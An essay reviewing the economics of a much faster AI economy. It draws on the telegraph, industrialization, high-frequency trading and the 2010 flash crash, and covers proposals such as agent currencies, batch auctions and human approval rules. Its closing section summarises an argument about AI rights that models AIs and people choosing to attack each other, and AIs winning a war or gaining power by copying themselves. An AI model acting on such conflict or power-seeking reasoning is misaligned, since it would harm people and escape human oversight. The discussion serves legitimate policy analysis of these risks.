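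Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Imas calls these jobs the "relational sector" and includes teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and artists. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with fewer workers and more automation, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

Imas expects people to want more of this work as they get richer. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Those figures don't show that customers were paying for human contact, because no machine could have replaced most of the staff.

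An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tests the preference more directly. Participants bid for art prints that a person had made or that AI had helped to make. Telling them that a print was the only copy raised the value they placed on human-made work by 44 percent and on AI-assisted work by 21 percent. People seem to feel that AI could always produce another one. Art prints are very different from nursing or teaching, and Imas says economists badly need data on other jobs.

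Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference for human work could have a large effect. Suppose a customer's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods, L is the amount of human services and e is about 2.72. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But L stays at 1 because there are only so many people, while K keeps growing. When K is 1, customers spend 9 percent of their money on human services. When K is 5 they spend 52 percent, and when K is 10 they spend 99 percent, because another machine-made product is worth almost nothing to them.

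Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of the economy to approach zero, partly because machines can keep inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough horses and yogurt would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people found many other things to buy. Spending on armies and lawsuits also has no natural limit, because each side wants to outdo the other.

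People's time is also limited, and an hour spent at a concert played by humans can't be spent on something a machine may do better. Many people already prefer Waymo's driverless taxis to cars with drivers. Trammell thinks rich customers with that preference wouldn't choose a human driver even if the ride were free.

Workers could still earn well from a small share of a huge economy, and Trammell thinks real wages may rise even as labour's share falls. Imas claims that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, but not that labour's share will hold steady. He is less hopeful about poorer countries, which have grown by making standardized goods for rich ones.

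In Hanson's world, nearly all the customers for human services would be other people. A barista who takes two minutes to make a coffee would keep a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a person, waiting for what feels like 33 hours. An em that wanted company could find it among other ems. Patel similarly argues that AIs can trade with one another without buying services from people, while people keep spending part of their income on what AIs make.

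The money for human wages would therefore have to come from people's investments or from government payments. If people spend half of every dollar on one another's services, a dollar of dividends produces 50 cents of wages, then another 25 cents when the workers spend their pay, and so on, for a total of one dollar in wages. If they spend only a tenth this way, the total is about 11 cents. A café worker with no shares could earn a good living as long as the customers' investments kept growing.

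## What happened when some people, firms or markets became much faster than others?

The reader who expected a fast AI to surround itself with copies saw this as a break with the past. In that reader's view, every earlier newcomer that was powerful and suddenly began working much faster than its neighbours either sped them up or slowed down to their pace, rather than carrying on without them. The claim fits the transatlantic telegraph well and the spread of industry only in part. It fits farming and computerized share trading badly, because many of the slower people in both were displaced.

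### The telegraph and the price of cotton

Until the summer of 1866, news crossed the Atlantic by steamship, usually in about ten days. On 28 July a telegraph cable began to carry messages between Britain and the United States, and the delay fell to about a day. This mattered to New York merchants who bought cotton to sell in Liverpool, because they had to guess what it would fetch when it arrived. Cotton made up more than half of American exports and a third of British imports. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) used the cable to measure how faster news changed this trade.

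Merchants couldn't have prepared for the cable, because nobody knew when or whether it would work. An attempt in 1857 ended when the cable snapped. A second cable, in 1858, was too slow for business and failed after three weeks, and a Boston newspaper asked whether it had been a humbug. Another cable broke in 1865. A sudden change in the cotton trade straight after July 1866 was therefore probably caused by the telegraph and not by anyone preparing for it.

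Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and freight costs, mostly from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*, for 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after it. Both newspapers also printed dated prices from the other side of the Atlantic, so she could work out which Liverpool price a New York merchant knew on any given day.

The delay in news crossing the Atlantic could be expensive. On 30 September 1865, demand from English cotton mills rose, and within two days the Liverpool cotton price went from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound. The next steamship reached New York on 2 October with prices from 23 September, before the rise. New York merchants therefore traded on an outdated Liverpool price for nine days, until news of the change arrived on 9 October. The New York price then jumped at once, and merchants shipped unusually large amounts of cotton.

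| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of Liverpool news in New York | 10 working days | 1.3 working days |
| Average price gap between the two cities | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
| Average daily exports, New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The average price gap fell by 35 percent, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93 percent. Exports rose by 37 percent. Their variance more than doubled because merchants now responded to every change in English demand instead of to imprecise, outdated information about it.

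The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so a recovering cotton trade might have produced the same pattern. Steinwender adjusted for transport costs and the supply of cotton, and left out four weeks in May 1866 when fear of a European war had made exporting unprofitable, but the drop in the price gap hardly changed. She also studied changes in how long news took to arrive, since weather delayed some steamships and the cable occasionally broke down. Over the two years, each extra day of delay was associated with about 23 percent more variance in the price gap. She found the same relationship when she compared days within a single year, though the estimate was less precise. Before the cable, New York prices followed the latest Liverpool price that merchants could have known, while newer prices still on their way by ship had no effect.

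She puts the gain from the telegraph at about 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports. The fall in price distortions was equivalent to abolishing a tariff of roughly 7 percent. About three quarters of the gain came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more of it. These figures depend on her estimates of how supply and demand respond to price, and they leave out later benefits such as cotton futures trading, which began a few years later.

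Many merchants benefited from the cable because they didn't have to own it to use it. Newsrooms at both cotton exchanges gave members the telegraphed prices free. The trade had just as many competing merchants after the cable as before, so no small group seems to have used the new speed to take over. Some people probably lost, though. Merchants who had profited from wide price gaps would have earned less on each bale, and the workload of New York dockers would have varied more from day to day.

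Suppose one firm had owned the cable and kept the news to itself. In September 1865 it could have bought 1,000 bales in New York before anyone else there heard that the Liverpool price had risen. A bale weighed about 400 pounds, so an extra 2.5 pence a pound would have brought in roughly £4,200, if the Liverpool price held until the cotton arrived. Much of that would have been lost by slower traders, who sold their cotton for too little because they hadn't heard the news.

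This case supports the claim about history. The telegraph sped up merchants on both sides of the ocean, but they still waited for ships that were no faster than before. *How information frictions affect trade and price patterns*, Steinwender's shorter account of the research, suggests that software that forecasts demand from live data could have effects as large as the telegraph's. Her argument applies where goods take time to arrive and demand is hard to predict.

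### Industry and the countries that came late

Industrial machinery spread much more slowly than cotton prices. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson for Forethought, which studies advanced AI. Other countries could buy or copy British machines, and many eventually did. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technologies already developed elsewhere.

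Catching up can still take longer than anyone's lifetime. Suppose two countries start with equal incomes. One industrializes and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other keeps growing at the pace of a farming economy, which doubles about every 900 years. After a century, the first country is 6.7 times as rich. If the second then starts copying the first and grows by 6 percent a year, it needs another 50 years to catch up. The fast country did eventually speed up the slower one, consistent with the claim about history, but four generations in the slower country lived and died before the catching up began.

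Many countries haven't caught up yet. In 2022, average output per person in the United States was still about seven times India's. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that India made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 but only about 2 percent in 1900. Much of that decline in share reflects growth elsewhere. But Indian spinners and weavers also lost customers at home to cheap cloth from British mills, while Britain controlled India's trade policy.

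The same thing happened to workers inside the countries that industrialized. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives the example of the mass-produced car, which raised the pay of machinists and car designers by making their work more valuable, but lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands. Car factories sped up the US economy as a whole even though some workers lost pay. Whether a fast newcomer helps those around it therefore depends partly on whether one looks at whole countries or individual people.

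### Could a fast country leave the others behind?

Davidson's essay asks whether a country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others put together, without attacking anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't, because a country with twice its neighbour's output keeps exactly that lead if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks advanced AI could change this. If a country can spend its output on more AI workers, which then produce more output, its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. One formula with this property is

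Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − c × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and c is a constant. If c is 0.01, a country that starts with an output of 2 reaches 10 after 40 years, while a country that starts with 1 reaches only 1.67. A lead of two to one has become six to one, though both countries follow the same rule.

Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson replies that a lead in AI might first raise the American share. If American output relative to the rest of the world rose eightfold, as Britain's did, it would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, and the United States would produce 73 percent of world output.

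The objection that Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader, as they copied Britain. A commenter on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that people can copy only at human speed. Engineers have to buy a new product, take it apart, understand it and set up a factory to make their own version. If this takes two years and the leader releases a new generation of products every two years, the copiers are one generation behind. If AI makes the leader 100 times as fast, a generation lasts about a week, and the copiers are 100 generations behind by the time they finish.

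Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing, since it starts with more clues. That would restore the old pattern if the copiers' AI were as good as the leader's. If their AI made them only ten times as fast, copying would take about ten weeks and they would be ten generations behind. The disagreement was therefore about how far ahead in AI the leader would be, and for how long. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could matter enormously if AI were improving very quickly, but expected the laggards to get equally good AI once that improvement slowed.

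Davidson and the commenter agreed that many of the new factories would be in other countries, but disagreed about how much those countries would gain. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so Davidson expected American AIs to do much of their manufacturing in places like Germany, where local companies might keep a large part of the profit. The commenter replied that European colonizers had built factories, mines, plantations and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often by trade and without violence, and that the Europeans had still come out ahead. Another comment applied Davidson's reasoning to the year 1500. Europeans had good ships, but most of the world's labour and raw materials lay elsewhere and several European powers were competing for them, so by that reasoning people in the rest of the world should have captured most of the gains.

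Davidson called the comparison "chilling" but noted that the German government could tax factories on German soil. A colony couldn't do that for its own benefit, because the colonizers controlled its government. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace added that some weaker countries now have nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't dictate to Russia. Davidson replied that a country with a large enough technological lead might eventually be able to disable those weapons.

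The colonial comparison is good evidence that having factories nearby doesn't guarantee a share of the profits, but weaker evidence about what would happen between countries that can tax, bargain and defend themselves. Few people in the colonies had a bargaining position like that of ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines the most advanced chip factories need. ASML could refuse to work with a leading AI developer and wait for a rival to make a better offer.

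### Foragers, farmers and factories

Hanson places industrialization in a much longer history, in which the economy suddenly began to grow much faster at least twice. In IEEE Spectrum, he estimates how long the world economy took to double in each era. For the earliest era, he uses population as a rough measure of output, because most extra food went into feeding more people.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before | How long the change took |
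|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | a few millennia |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | a few centuries |

Foragers live by hunting and gathering wild food. About 10,000 years ago, a few of the roughly 4 million then alive began to settle and farm, and their communities grew so fast that farmers soon made up most of humanity. Some foragers took up farming and joined this faster growth. Others did not, and they lost their land to farmers, who kept growing in number and could feed many more people from each square kilometre.

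Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to measure how far each new way of life replaced the one before. He combined the output of the old way (x) and the new way (y) with the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

and looked for the value of a that best matched the history of world output. When a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. When it is higher, each way of life gets in the other's way, and when it is lower, each helps the other. For the change from foraging to farming, the best fit was 2.4. At that value, if foragers and farmers could each produce 100 units by themselves, together they would produce about 133 instead of 200. For the change from farming to industry it was only 0.094, which implies that the two helped each other a great deal.

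Hanson gives a plausible reason for the difference. Foragers and farmers competed for the same land and labour. Factories, by contrast, needed workers who were no longer needed on farms because farming had improved, and farmers could use industrial technology. If this is right, fast newcomers are most dangerous to their neighbours when both need the same scarce resources.

The numbers are less reliable. Hanson had 54 estimates of world output, and for the whole period before 10,000 BC he relied on a couple of population estimates. The low figure for industry may also reflect its spread from Britain to other countries over two centuries. That alone would make the change look gradual in world totals, even if factories wiped out the old trades wherever they opened.

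A group could also grow faster without its members living better. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the change to farming as replacing well-fed foragers with a hundred times as many badly fed farmers. When farmers learned to grow more than they needed, tax collectors took the surplus, which then supported governments, cities and specialists. So the gains from the first great speed-up went largely to people who appeared later, and the farmers may have been worse off than the foragers they replaced.

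If a third change followed the same pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to every month, and Hanson uses this as one of the estimates behind his em economy. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reviews several sets of data on growth before modern times, including archaeological ones, and finds almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily over the long run. The speed-up around the industrial revolution could equally well have been a one-off. This finding challenges theories of smooth acceleration, whereas Hanson's theory has sudden steps. But two steps are very little to base a forecast on, particularly when the evidence for the earlier one is so thin.

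Yudkowsky doubted that farming and industry were useful comparisons for AI, and thought the only event of similar importance was the beginning of life. He points out in *The First World Takeover* that every living thing descends from the first molecule that could copy itself. That molecule had nothing to trade improvements with, because nothing else on Earth was improving. Hanson answered that a comparison can be useful when two things are alike in the ways that matter, even if they differ in every other way. For example, the cost of transporting a hammer depends on its weight and size but not its colour. He thought that research on economic growth had identified the features that matter for machine minds.

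The beginning of life is a poor guide to what happens to slow neighbours, although it would be the most extreme counterexample to the claim about history. Unlike rocks, people can own property, learn from a fast newcomer and sell things. How much these abilities would help them depends on the trade and ownership questions discussed earlier. Yudkowsky's comparison is more useful for considering how large a change AI could bring.

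### Trading faster than people can react

Share trading is closer to fast AI than the other cases, in which people still made the decisions, because computers took over the decisions too. Until the 1990s, people made many trades by shouting and signalling to one another on trading floors. Exchanges then replaced the floors with computers that match buyers and sellers. Sandberg recounts that delays of a second or more were normal around 2000, but that by 2010 they had shrunk to milliseconds and some firms traded shares in under 10 milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to something on a screen. In that time, a program that takes 10 milliseconds can respond 20 times.

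Long-term investors seem to have gained from automated trading. Sandberg cites 2011 research by Hendershott and colleagues that found it improved liquidity, meaning that investors could buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Prices also reflected new information better. If the gap between a share's buying and selling prices falls from 6 cents to 2, someone who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them pays middlemen $20 instead of $60.

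Some of the improvement had other causes. In 2001, American exchanges switched from pricing shares in sixteenths of a dollar to pricing them in cents, which made narrower gaps possible. To account for this, Hendershott and colleagues studied a later change that helped automated traders, which the New York Stock Exchange introduced for some shares before others. They found the clearest benefits in the shares of large companies.

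Floor traders couldn't catch up by adopting the new technology, as merchants could with the telegraph in 1866, because a trading program did the trading for them. Sandberg considers it obvious that human traders can't compete at these speeds. Some floor traders presumably found other work in finance. Firms needed people to design and supervise the programs, but that work called for different skills.

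Beyond a certain point, extra speed also stopped benefiting anyone except the firm that had it. When two firms want to make the same trade at the same price, the exchange serves the one whose order arrived first. Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond advantage could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But if every firm pays for new equipment that cuts its delay from 5 milliseconds to 4, the order of the queue doesn't change, and an investor saving for retirement gains nothing from the saved millisecond.

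Speed also left less time for checking. In 2013 the Israeli military tweeted about the 40th anniversary of the Yom Kippur war. Oil prices jumped, apparently because traders or their programs took the message for news of a new attack. A trader who stopped to verify it would have been too late. Sandberg adds that once prices start to move, even a trader who knows the truth may lose money by acting on it.

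The best-known failure was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to a report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the share market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

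That rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than at the start. This raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold even faster. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause, which gave other buyers time to come in.

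Kirilenko and co-authors later examined every trade in those futures and found that the high-frequency traders had behaved much as they did on ordinary days. These traders hadn't started the fall, but they normally held contracts only briefly and in small amounts, so they couldn't absorb such a large sale. Each program worked as designed, but together they made the fall worse.

People outside the trading firms lost money. Some had standing orders to sell a share if its price dropped, and their brokers carried out those orders at absurdly low prices. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at more than 60 percent above or below the earlier price, but an investor whose shares had sold for 40 percent below it had to accept the loss. So even when machines trade mostly with one another, they can immediately affect slower people who use the same market. A fast AI economy could likewise hurt people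 even if they found it hard to influence.

Most sudden price swings go unnoticed. Neil Johnson and co-authors counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. According to Sandberg's summary, such events happen when trading programs outnumber the different strategies and have too little time to process information, so many programs do the same thing at once. The count doesn't measure how much harm these swings did, and prices usually recovered before a person could have made a trade. But it suggests that machines at these speeds behave differently as a group, which nobody could have learned by watching slower markets.

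### What the slower side could buy

Two of these cases clearly contradict the claim that fast newcomers always either speed up their neighbours or slow down themselves. Farmers pushed many foragers aside, and trading programs replaced the people on the trading floor. Industry also contradicts it for the workers whose trades disappeared and, for a century or more, for much of the world. The cases give even less support to the idea that the fast side slows down. None of the newcomers chose to work at their neighbours' pace out of concern for them, and cotton merchants waited for ships because they had no other way of moving cotton.

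Where slower people did well, they could usually buy the source of the speed or its results. The telegraph gave cotton merchants better information, and they still decided what to ship. People can't buy faster neurons, which is one reason to think AI will be different, but the merchants couldn't buy them either. Someone who asks a fast AI for advice and then acts on it is in much the same position as the merchants, while someone whose job is making the decisions that the AI now makes is in the position of the floor trader.

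The same person can both gain and lose from faster trading. A floor trader who lost a job to a program also had a pension, and the pension fund could now trade shares more cheaply. This would have been poor compensation for most traders' lost salaries, but millions of savers who had never worked on a trading floor benefited without losing anything. Fast AI might similarly benefit people as customers and owners while harming some of them as workers. But share trading employed very few people. If AI replaced workers in most occupations, far fewer people would get the benefits without losing work.

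Access matters as well as price. The cotton exchanges gave every member the same news at the same time, whereas a private cable would have let its owner profit at the others' expense. AI services today are somewhere in between. Anyone can pay to use many of the leading models at ordinary speeds, but OpenAI offers its fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol only to a few customers. That restriction matters little to someone drafting a letter but could matter a lot in a market that rewards whoever acts first.

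Some earlier newcomers also needed other people as customers or suppliers. A cable company earned nothing unless merchants sent messages, and British mills needed American cotton and foreign buyers for their cloth. High-frequency traders make part of their money from slower investors, and would have only one another to trade with if those investors left. Farmers, by contrast, needed very little from foragers except their land. AIs that could do one another's work and buy one another's products would be more like the farmers, at least once they no longer depended on human-run mines, power stations and factories.

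The biggest difference may be how much time people have to adjust. If the change to farming took 3,000 years, or about 120 generations, a forager's descendants had plenty of time to become farmers. Industrialization took three centuries, or about 12 generations. That was too fast for many hand weavers, but their children could learn to work in a mill. Each of these changes took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If that held again, the next change would take less than 15 years, and most of the people who lost their work would still be of working age when it ended.

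A shorter change would be less harsh if people could take up AI faster than they took up farming or machinery, and there are signs that they can. More than a billion people started using AI within a few years, and learning to type a question takes much less time than learning to run a farm. But the mill workers' children had jobs because the mills couldn't run without them. If AI could both design and run the new businesses, learning to use it quickly would help people as customers, but it would help them as workers only in jobs that still needed a person.

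## Can rules decide how closely the fast and slow economies are joined?

The rules people choose could affect how closely a market of fast AIs stays tied to the human economy, and how much harm that economy suffers if the market fails. Cotton merchants shared in the gains from the telegraph partly because their exchanges' rules gave every member the news free, and a rule that automatically paused trading helped to end the flash crash of 2010.

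The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy can be planned, or it can arise by accident as more companies start using agents. Its permeability is how much events in the agents' market affect the human economy, and vice versa. A closed test market where agents trade imaginary goods is planned and has low permeability. Agents that book flights and rent computers with ordinary money form an accidental market with high permeability, and in practice they are taking part in the existing economy.

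Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless someone intervenes, a huge economy of AI agents will form without planning and be very closely connected to the human economy. Some separation might still arise by itself if AIs and people found it hard to deal with each other.

The agents' market can be highly permeable without being integrated with the human economy. If AI firms traded only with one another, little would depend on human work or choices, but the firms could still drive up everyone's electricity prices. Sealing the market off completely would prevent this, but Tomašev and colleagues say such a market "would be useless". Its agents couldn't buy electricity or sell a drug design to a hospital, so they wouldn't benefit anyone outside it.

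### Why partial separation might protect people

Suppose a company lets its AI purchasing agents spend from its main account, which holds $10 million. A fault makes the agents bid against one another for computing time, and they spend it all before anyone notices. The company can't pay its suppliers, and some of them can't pay theirs. If the agents could have spent only from a separate account holding $500,000 of that money, the company would have lost 5 percent and still paid its bills.

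This kind of protection gets weaker as the agents' market grows. If 2 percent of a country's trade goes through that market and half of it stops, the country loses 1 percent of its trade. If 60 percent goes through it, the country loses 30 percent in the same failure, which people would feel however carefully companies had separated their accounts.

Financial barriers also don't help people who lose their jobs to AI. An accountant whose employer switches to AI agents loses her job no matter what currency the agents use to pay one another. Tomašev and colleagues consider such job losses perhaps the biggest problem with a permeable agent economy. A barrier could protect the accountant only by stopping agents from selling accounting to human businesses, which would then lose the cheaper service.

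### A currency for agents

One way to separate the two economies is to give agents their own currency. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that every person could receive the same amount, which their agent would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. Two agents might try to book the same beach hotel for their owners. One could let the other have it in return for some of the other's currency, then spend that currency on something its owner cares about more.

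People would still need to exchange this currency for ordinary money, and regulators could limit how much. Suppose each company could exchange at most $50,000 a day in either direction. In a panic, a company with $2 million in agent currency would need 40 days to withdraw it all, which would give regulators time to find out what had gone wrong. But the same limit would hurt a healthy company that earned $200,000 a day in agent currency and had to pay wages in dollars, because it could exchange only a quarter of its income.

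That company would look for a way around the limit. A private dealer might offer it 90 cents in cash for each dollar's worth of agent currency, and if enough companies accepted, the official limit would no longer separate the two economies. Lending could also connect them. If a bank lends $1 million against agent currency worth $1.5 million and the currency loses two thirds of its value, the bank can lose $500,000 even if no one has exchanged any currency.

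A more basic problem is that nobody has to use the new currency. Programs that pay through x402 already use a digital currency tied to the dollar, and companies have little reason to prefer money that is harder to spend. Tomašev and colleagues suggest linking agent currencies to shared computing resources, which would give people a reason to hold them. Equal allowances would also require proof, perhaps from an eye scan, that each account belonged to a different person. Otherwise, one person could claim thousands of allowances. Even with such proof, people with better agents might get more from the same allowance.

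### Taking away the reward for speed

Rules can also reduce the benefit of being slightly faster than everyone else. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes such a rule for financial exchanges. One firm had spent about $300 million on a cable that cut a message's round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders paid to use it because two investments that followed the same share index were traded, one in each city. When one price moved, the first trader to react could buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one.

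Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of an opportunity of this kind fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per unit traded stayed about the same. Faster trading had only raised the speed a trader needed to earn that profit. Budish and colleagues argue that ordinary investors pay for the race, because dealers who risk losing money to a faster trader offer everyone worse prices.

They propose frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect sealed orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time.

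Suppose a seller offers a share at $10.00, and then news makes it worth $10.05. Ann's program bids $10.02, and Ben's bid of $10.04 arrives a millisecond later. On an ordinary exchange, Ann gets the share for $10.00 because her bid arrived first. In a batch auction, Ben gets it because he bid more. Any price between the two bids would leave one buyer for the one share, so the exchange uses the midpoint, $10.03. Next time, Ann has to bid more to win, and a faster cable would hardly help her. Competition between them pushes the price toward $10.05, so the seller no longer loses much by reacting slowly to the news.

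A millisecond still matters if the batch happens to close between the two bids. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for two traders who are equally likely to win when they land in the same batch. If the batch lasts L and the slower trader is d behind, the slower one wins with probability

½ × (L − d) / L

as long as d is no greater than L. If d is greater, the slower trader always misses the batch.

| Length of batch | Chance of winning when 1 millisecond behind | Chance when 10 minutes behind |
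|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 25% | 0 |
| 3 milliseconds | 33% | 0 |
| 100 milliseconds | 49.5% | 0 |
| 1 hour | almost 50% | 42% |
| 1 day | almost 50% | 49.7% |

Holding an auction every tenth of a second puts fast programs on nearly equal terms with one another but does not help a person who takes ten minutes to reply. A market that included people would need to collect orders for an hour or more before each auction.

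Longer batches have drawbacks. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) points out that everyone has to wait for the batch to close, including those for whom waiting is expensive, and that traders can't be sure their orders will go through. An hour's wait costs very little at today's growth rates but would cost more in an economy that grew much faster.

Batch auctions may also do little to prevent crashes. According to *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), short batches reduce a trade's effect on prices only if the trade is smaller than the usual volume in one interval. A sale as large as the one behind the flash crash would still move the price a great deal. Auctions would have to run about once an hour to make prices significantly more stable, and people might then set up other markets to trade between auctions.

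Major exchanges had not adopted the proposal by the time of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), but several European markets run similar batch auctions alongside ordinary continuous trading. The European regulator reported in April 2026 that continuous trading had declined between 2022 and 2025, while these auctions and some other kinds of trading had grown. Traders will evidently use batch auctions by choice, but this doesn't show that the auctions have ended the race for speed, because anyone can still race in the continuous market.

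Exchanges can also delay orders. The American exchange IEX holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains. During the delay, the exchange can update the prices of certain waiting orders, so a fast trader has less chance to buy at an outdated price. Because the delay is equal for all orders, it doesn't change who is first in the queue.

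### Would these rules work for AI agents?

Batch auctions would suit agents that buy standard goods, such as electricity or computing time, where buyers care mostly about price. Restaurants and builders differ in more than price, but the deadline for offers suggested earlier for Microsoft's simulated market would work much like a batch auction.

Sealed offers could also limit what Tomašev and colleagues call "high-frequency negotiation". They expect agents to haggle faster and faster to get their owners the best deal, much as trading firms compete to react first. If each side could make only one offer, haggling faster would gain nothing. But the rule removes only the advantage of speed, so an owner with a better agent could still get better prices, as happened in Anthropic's trial market.

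A delay like IEX's would let a shop's software update its prices before a faster program bought at the old ones. A shopkeeper who updated prices by hand would need a delay of minutes or hours, and buyers' agents might go to a shop without a delay.

Circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far, are harder to apply to AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version in which automated overseers freeze a faulty agent or hold a suspicious payment. Shares trade on a limited number of exchanges that can stop together, whereas agents can make deals anywhere on the internet. Freezing agents can also do harm, for instance if one was about to order medicine for a hospital.

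The length of a pause matters as well. A five-second pause in 2010 gave trading programs time to return to the market, but no person can investigate a crash in five seconds. An hour-long pause would prevent losses while it lasted, but an AI 1,000 times as fast as the regulator could do weeks of planning in that hour.

### Requiring human approval

The law could instead require a person to approve some decisions, such as any purchase above $10,000. This might work better than leaving each company to set its own policy. In the earlier example, the manufacturer that waited for a manager's approval fell far behind the other. If both had to wait, neither would fall behind, but production costs would fall more slowly, which would hurt their customers.

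Companies could avoid the rule by having an agent split a $1 million purchase into 200 purchases of $5,000. They could also comply without giving anyone real control. Someone who has to approve 500 purchases in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably start approving them without reading them.

Tomašev and colleagues consider traditional human approval inadequate for a market this fast. They would have AIs check everything and pass only the most difficult or important cases to people. Suppose agents make 10 million deals a day. If one set of AIs flags 1 in 10,000 as suspicious and another settles 95 percent of those, 50 cases are left. At half an hour each, three or four people could review them in a day. But those people would depend on the AIs to find the right 50, and AIs of the same kind might all miss the same fraud.

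### Contract and property rights for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage if they can pursue their own goals as well as people can. Companies already have these rights. Granting them to AIs is meant to prevent violent conflict by giving AIs and people a reason to keep trading.

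Under present law an AI is property. Its owner can switch it off or take whatever it earns, so it can't rely on anyone's promise to pay it. Salib and Goldstein use made-up payoffs to illustrate the resulting danger.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

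A treaty wouldn't solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other. Courts could, however, enforce small contracts, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Each side then does best by continuing to trade, as long as it trusts the other not to attack. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too.

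The calculation counts a gain in the distant future the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that a more realistic version would generally just need more trades, but more trades may not be enough in a fast economy. With one trade a day and 3 percent annual growth, an endless series of trades is worth about 37,000 today. If the economy doubles every month, the same series is worth only about 130, so daily trades can never add up to 5,000, however long they continue. Trade would have to become much more frequent, or more valuable as the economy grew, and people's slowness could prevent both.

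Salib and Goldstein support their claim that trade encourages peace with an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of that conflict think at about the same speed, and neither side can copy itself.

Peace might also leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 percent from fighting, so it should accept any peaceful division that gave it more. But if AIs became strong enough to win nine times out of ten, they could expect 72 percent from a war and people only 8 percent. People would then have reason to accept a peaceful share of 9 percent.

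Salib and Goldstein admit that their plan fails if people have nothing left that AIs want. To delay this, they suggest the law could forbid AIs from getting better at certain jobs that people still do best. Such a law might keep surgeons employed, but patients would be worse off if AIs could have learned to operate more safely. The law could enforce restrictions like this with fines, because an AI that owned property would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a general right to copy or improve themselves, since either could quickly make them so powerful that they would no longer need peace with people.

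Owning property could make an AI more powerful, for example by letting it buy computers or political influence. Salib and Goldstein think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because an AI strong enough for this to matter would attack anyway without them. Their argument depends on the assumption that conflict is almost certain if AIs have no rights.

These rights could also weaken the connection people have to the AI economy as owners of AIs. If an AI costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20, its human owner now makes $18 an hour. An AI that kept its own earnings might pay its former owner nothing. It could also sign contracts with other AIs without going through a human company. The plan would protect trade between people and AIs, but it might cost people the income they would need most if their wages collapsed.

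### Who could enforce the rules?

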